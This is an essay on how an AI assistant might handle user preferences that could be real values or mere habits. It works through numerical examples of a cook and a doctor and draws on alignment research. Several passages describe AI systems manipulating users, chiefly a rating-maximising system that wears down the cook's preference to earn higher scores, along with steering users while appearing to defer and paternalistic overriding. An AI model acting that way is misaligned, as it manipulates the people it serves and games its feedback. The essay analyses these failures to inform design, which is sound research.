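Both sides of the dispute about intrinsic weight need a separate principle about which decisions belong to whom. Someone who respects all considered preferences has to explain why the neighbours' preference that the man stay out of his tank shouldn't count. A hedonist can ignore that preference if it never affects how the neighbours feel. But if the thought of him in the tank upsets them, their distress counts like any other, and enough of it would justify keeping him out.

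## Design argument: what a learning system should do when it cannot tell

An assistant often has to act before anyone has settled whether a preference is a value or a mistake. Suppose a household system is planning tonight's dinner. The cook has made stew by hand for years, and letting the machine make it would save her an hour. The system can't tell from her past choices whether she loves cooking or just does it out of habit, and it doesn't have time before dinner to run every test for bias. It could still follow any of five policies.

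### Five policies

The system could learn the preference as part of the reward by adding a feature for "she cooked this herself", estimating its weight from her choices, and trading it off against time and money. When this fails, the weight is usually wrong. If she cooks only out of habit, the system may put the habit ahead of things she cares about more.

A constraint is a cruder approach, under which the system never makes dinner by machine, however much time that would save. Nobody has to estimate a weight, and anyone can check whether the system kept the rule. But a constraint applies no matter how much difficulty it causes, so the system would leave the onions for her to chop even if she came home with a broken wrist.

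A system that corrects for the preference as a bias estimates what she would choose without the habit or a false belief, then acts on that estimate. This works well if she wrongly thinks the machine's stew is worse. But if she values cooking itself, the system takes it away from her, and the mistake is hard to discover because the system can treat her complaints as further signs of bias.

The system could also ask her and act on the answer, which may give it information that her behaviour doesn't contain. But questions take up her time, and she may not know why she cooks.

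Finally, it could leave the decision with her, setting out the options each evening and letting her pick one without having to explain herself. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. However, deciding can be tiring, and a system can steer people while appearing to defer to them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, deducts eight points for making an important decision for the user, four for subtler steering such as biased framing, and two for not saying that the decision is the user's. An assistant can avoid the two-point penalty with a stock sentence, but judges may easily miss the subtler steering.

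### A worked example

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that cooking is a real value, worth 10 to the cook tonight, and a 40 percent chance that it is worth nothing. Honouring the preference costs 4 in lost time. A reliable question costs 0.5. The average results are

honour: 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2

override: 0

ask: 0.6 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 = 3.1

Asking does best because the system then gives up the 4 only when cooking matters to her. This saves 1.6 on average, or 1.1 after subtracting the 0.5 lost by asking.

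A system that had learned the preference as part of the reward would value it at 6 on average and honour it. A system that treated the preference as a constraint would also honour it. If the sacrifice needed to honour it rose to 7, the first system would use the machine and score 0, while the second would still honour the preference and lose 1 on average.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in general. An agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on household tasks, with language models playing the users. The method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for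 a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

The method also takes into account that a user may correct the system afterwards. If corrections are easy, asking first is often pointless, but this is less true of process preferences. A cook who finds the stew too salty can send it back, but if she comes home to a finished dinner that she wanted to make, no correction will restore her chance to make it.

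The answer might also be in her messages or notes. In Wang, Liu and Wang's model (*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, 2026), each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 percent chance. At some point, it is better to ask her than to search again.

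If the cook knows what she wants, leaving the decision with her scores 3.6, plus or minus the value she places on deciding. If deciding is a burden that subtracts 2, the total is 1.6, and the system would have done better to honour the preference without consulting her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes a general case for deference. In its model, a robot that is unsure what a fairly rational person wants gains by letting her switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the case is weaker if the robot is confident and the person is irrational. Suppose the system assigns a 95 percent probability to the cook valuing cooking, but estimates that she picks the wrong option one time in five. Acting on her presumed preference for cooking scores 5.5 and letting her choose scores about 4.5, so the system would make her cook even on evenings when she asked for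 the machine. Confidence that someone has a process value can therefore lead to paternalism too.

### When the answer is unreliable

Let r be the chance that the cook's answer is right, whether or not she values cooking. Asking and following the answer then scores

0.6 × r × 6 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 4 − 0.5 = 5.2r − 2.1

This is above 2, the score for honouring the preference, only if r is at least 79 percent. If r is below 69 percent, even a question that carried no penalty would be useless, because the system should honour the preference whatever she says.

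Real answers may come close to these limits. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. If each change counts as an error, asking the cook scores between 2.8 and 2.1.

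Even a steady answer can be wrong. If everyone who values cooking says so, and a fraction f of those who cook out of habit also say they value it, asking scores 3.1 − 1.6f. Asking is therefore worse than simply honouring the preference once f exceeds about 0.7.

The question can also influence the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. The same cook might give different answers to "Do you enjoy cooking?" and "Would you like a free hour tonight?", and both could be sincere.

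### When overriding is itself a wrong

So far, the example covers only what the cook gains or loses from how dinner is made. But she may also have a complaint about the system's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes paternalism as treatment that people would prefer not to receive and whose only justification is that it makes them better off. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) reports the argument that such treatment violates a right of autonomy even when its consequences are good.

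Suppose that overriding the cook's wishes wrongs her, and that this counts as a loss of 3. If she says that she doesn't mind the machine, using it wrongs nobody and asking still scores 3.1. But she might reveal that cooking is only a habit and still insist on being left alone. If she would insist on this whenever cooking isn't a real value for her, asking scores 3.1 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.9.

| Policy | Reliable answer | Answer right 75% of the time | Overriding her wishes costs 3 |
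|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Override | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Counting the wrong also lowers the confidence that the system needs before it defers. A 10 percent chance that the preference reflects a real value is then enough, whereas if the wrong is left out, honouring the preference beats overriding it only when that chance is above 40 percent.

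How serious the wrong is depends on why she objects. Arneson uses the term "soft paternalism" for the view that interference can be justified only when the person's action wasn't substantially voluntary. On that view, overriding a cook who has been misled about the machine would be easier to defend, although the system could usually just tell her the truth.

People who believe in a right to autonomy may reject the 3 altogether, because a large enough time saving would outweigh it. A constraint represents their view better than a term in the reward, which is a good reason to use one for decisions that clearly belong to the person, provided she can lift it herself.

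### When the system changes the preference

These calculations treat the cook's preference as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems whose actions change what people want. They show that a system can score well by making people easier to satisfy.

Suppose the cook rates each evening, giving a 6 when she cooks and a 2 when the machine does. After ten evenings of machine-made dinners she stops minding, and from then on she gives them an 8. Over thirty evenings, her ratings total 180 whether she or the machine cooks. Over a year, they total 2,190 if she cooks and 2,860 if the machine does. A system that maximises her ratings over a year would therefore train her out of caring about cooking, although nobody designed it to.

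Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible preferences and no way back. If ratings after the change are higher on average than the best that the system could achieve without it, then a system that looks far enough ahead will bring the change about. They also compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Five of them would affect the cook roughly as follows:

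| What the system maximises | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Her ratings as she gives them | Wears the preference down if that pays off later |
| Her final view of the whole period | Wears it down, and ignores what she wanted earlier |
| What she wanted at the start | May keep her cooking after she has had enough |
| What the designer thinks she should want | Depends on whether the designer is right |
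| Her ratings, without altering how her preferences would have developed | May leave the system little it can do |

Correcting for bias belongs in the fourth row, and it can fail even if the designer picks a preference the person really has. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that pursues this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

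They also propose allowing only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. The cook who loves cooking and the cook who has lost interest might both welcome help with the washing-up but would disagree about the machine. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show what training can reward but not how often real systems behave this way.

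*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against simply freezing preferences. It points out that standard training fits a model to a snapshot of people's preferences, while the people and the world keep changing. Kanwal and Tran would instead regulate how a system influences preferences, so that they change only in ways people endorse on reflection and not through manipulation. This seems the right aim, but someone has to judge which changes qualify. If the cook is happy with the machine after a year, her endorsement may itself result from the training.

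A developer could at least compare similar households with and without the system. If cooks lost interest much faster in the households with it, that would be a warning, although some might just be glad to be rid of a chore.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general assistant should not aim to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences may be incomplete, change over time or be morally unacceptable. They say an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. They accept that a learned reward is good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one thing off against another.

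They also argue that developers already train models on norms without calling them norms. A rater who judges whether a response is helpful or harmless is applying a standard for assistants, and may not want the response for herself.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulation, and it respects other people. For the cook, this would mean telling her what the machine can do and letting her decide. Anthropic's constitution has a similar norm for programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should fix it the user's way.

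An assistant can follow such norms without first working out whether a preference is a value or a bias. But the norms don't settle how often to interrupt someone, or what to do when her values conflict with her request. Zhi-Xuan also worked on the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, which compares expected rewards to decide when to ask a question, so a norm against assuming too much can work together with such a calculation.

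The replies since then mostly accept the criticism of preferences but disagree about what should replace them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse values treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should reflect people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects to relying on negotiation because parties with bad values may reach an agreement that endorses those values. A family might agree, for instance, that daughters need permission to go out and sons don't. The paper proposes setting a minimum standard first and acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people actually have.

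*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but it leaves both questions open. A minimum standard is easiest to defend when it protects other people, such as the daughters, and much harder to defend when it overrides a woman who only wants to spend an hour making stew.

### Why error does not settle the matter

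If researchers established that many people choose badly between cooking and the machine, it would not follow that a system should choose for them. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows that this is true even if all that matters is people's total welfare.

They compare free choice with the best mandate, meaning the single option that would do the most good if everyone had to take it. If people's choices are unrelated to what they want, the mandate is at least as good. Otherwise, which is better depends on how often people err and how much harm each error does.

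Imagine many cooks with the values in the example, so that 60 percent value cooking at 10 and the rest at nothing. Making everyone cook scores 2 on average and making everyone use the machine scores 0. Free choice scores 3.6 if everybody chooses well and 1 if everybody tosses a coin. If a share α choose well and the rest toss coins, it scores

3.6α + 1 × (1 − α) = 1 + 2.6α

which is above 2 whenever α is more than 38 percent. Free choice would therefore be better even if six cooks in ten chose at random.

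Evidence of irrational choices does not show that anyone lost much. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently between programmes against a disease depending on how the question described them. But every programme would save 200 of 600 people on average. As Manski and Sheshinski point out, someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved loses nothing by switching between them.

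Knowing how well each mandate would work also isn't enough. If treatment A succeeds for 60 percent of patients and treatment B for 50 percent, free choice could succeed for anywhere between 10 and 100 percent, depending on who needs which treatment and who picks it. In another of their examples, removing one of three options harmed people when they were very prone to error, helped them when they were moderately rational, and harmed them again when they were more rational. So choosing better doesn't always mean that people should have more freedom.

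Manski and Sheshinski add that planners also have limited rationality and rarely know enough to find the best policy. A developer who wants to correct people's biases is in the same position. Manski and Sheshinski's model also leaves out whatever people gain or lose from choosing for themselves.

### When other people bear the cost

Manski and Sheshinski quote John Stuart Mill's view that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for coercing him. But Mill allowed coercion to prevent harm to others, and a process can harm others just by being slow.

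Suppose a doctor likes to write every test-result letter herself, but an AI could send the letters a day earlier. If her preference has the same numbers as the cook's and each of twenty patients loses 0.5 by waiting, honouring it scores 2 − 10 = −8. Even if the system were certain that she valued writing the letters, the score would be 6 − 10 = −4. Asking her how much she cares would be pointless, because no answer would change the decision.

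If only four patients have worrying results and the delay would not harm the other sixteen, the AI could compromise by sending those four letters at once and leaving the rest to her.

As with the neighbours and the experience machine, adding up everyone's preferences would let a trivial delay to enough people outweigh anything the doctor cared about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives to counting all preferences equally, such as giving more weight to the people most affected or letting some of them veto a decision. A doctor could reasonably have a veto over letters sent in her name, but the case for giving her a veto over when a patient learns that he is ill seems weaker.

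Sometimes two people's process preferences conflict. The cook wants to make dinner every night, and her husband wants them to take turns. If a system adds up how strongly each feels, it rewards whoever exaggerates more. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) would have the system look for an arrangement that both could accept after fair discussion, using simple approximations when working that out in full would take too long. Here the system might propose that she cook five nights and he cook two, and see whether either objects.

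Developers can also impose their own view of how things should be done on users, for instance by making an assistant ask for approval before every action. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's rules coerce people, whoever set the rules is the source of the coercion, and that whether the rules are coercive depends on background conditions. One of these is presumably whether users can easily switch to another assistant.

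Asking can delay other people as well. Wang and colleagues study several agents that share one person's attention. A question that one agent could have answered for itself may hold up another agent that needs a reply. They prove that no method that ranks questions by considering each task separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were 18 to 31 percent lower on average than those of three common rules, although the model assumes that people's answers are always correct.

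In the cook's case, asking a reliable question was worth 1.1 more than honouring the preference without asking. If waiting for her answer delayed other people's tasks, and those delays lost more than 1.1 in total, the system should let her cook without asking. Asking early can reduce this loss. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. Before the results arrive, a hospital's system could ask the doctor which letters she wants to write, so that no patient has to wait for her reply.
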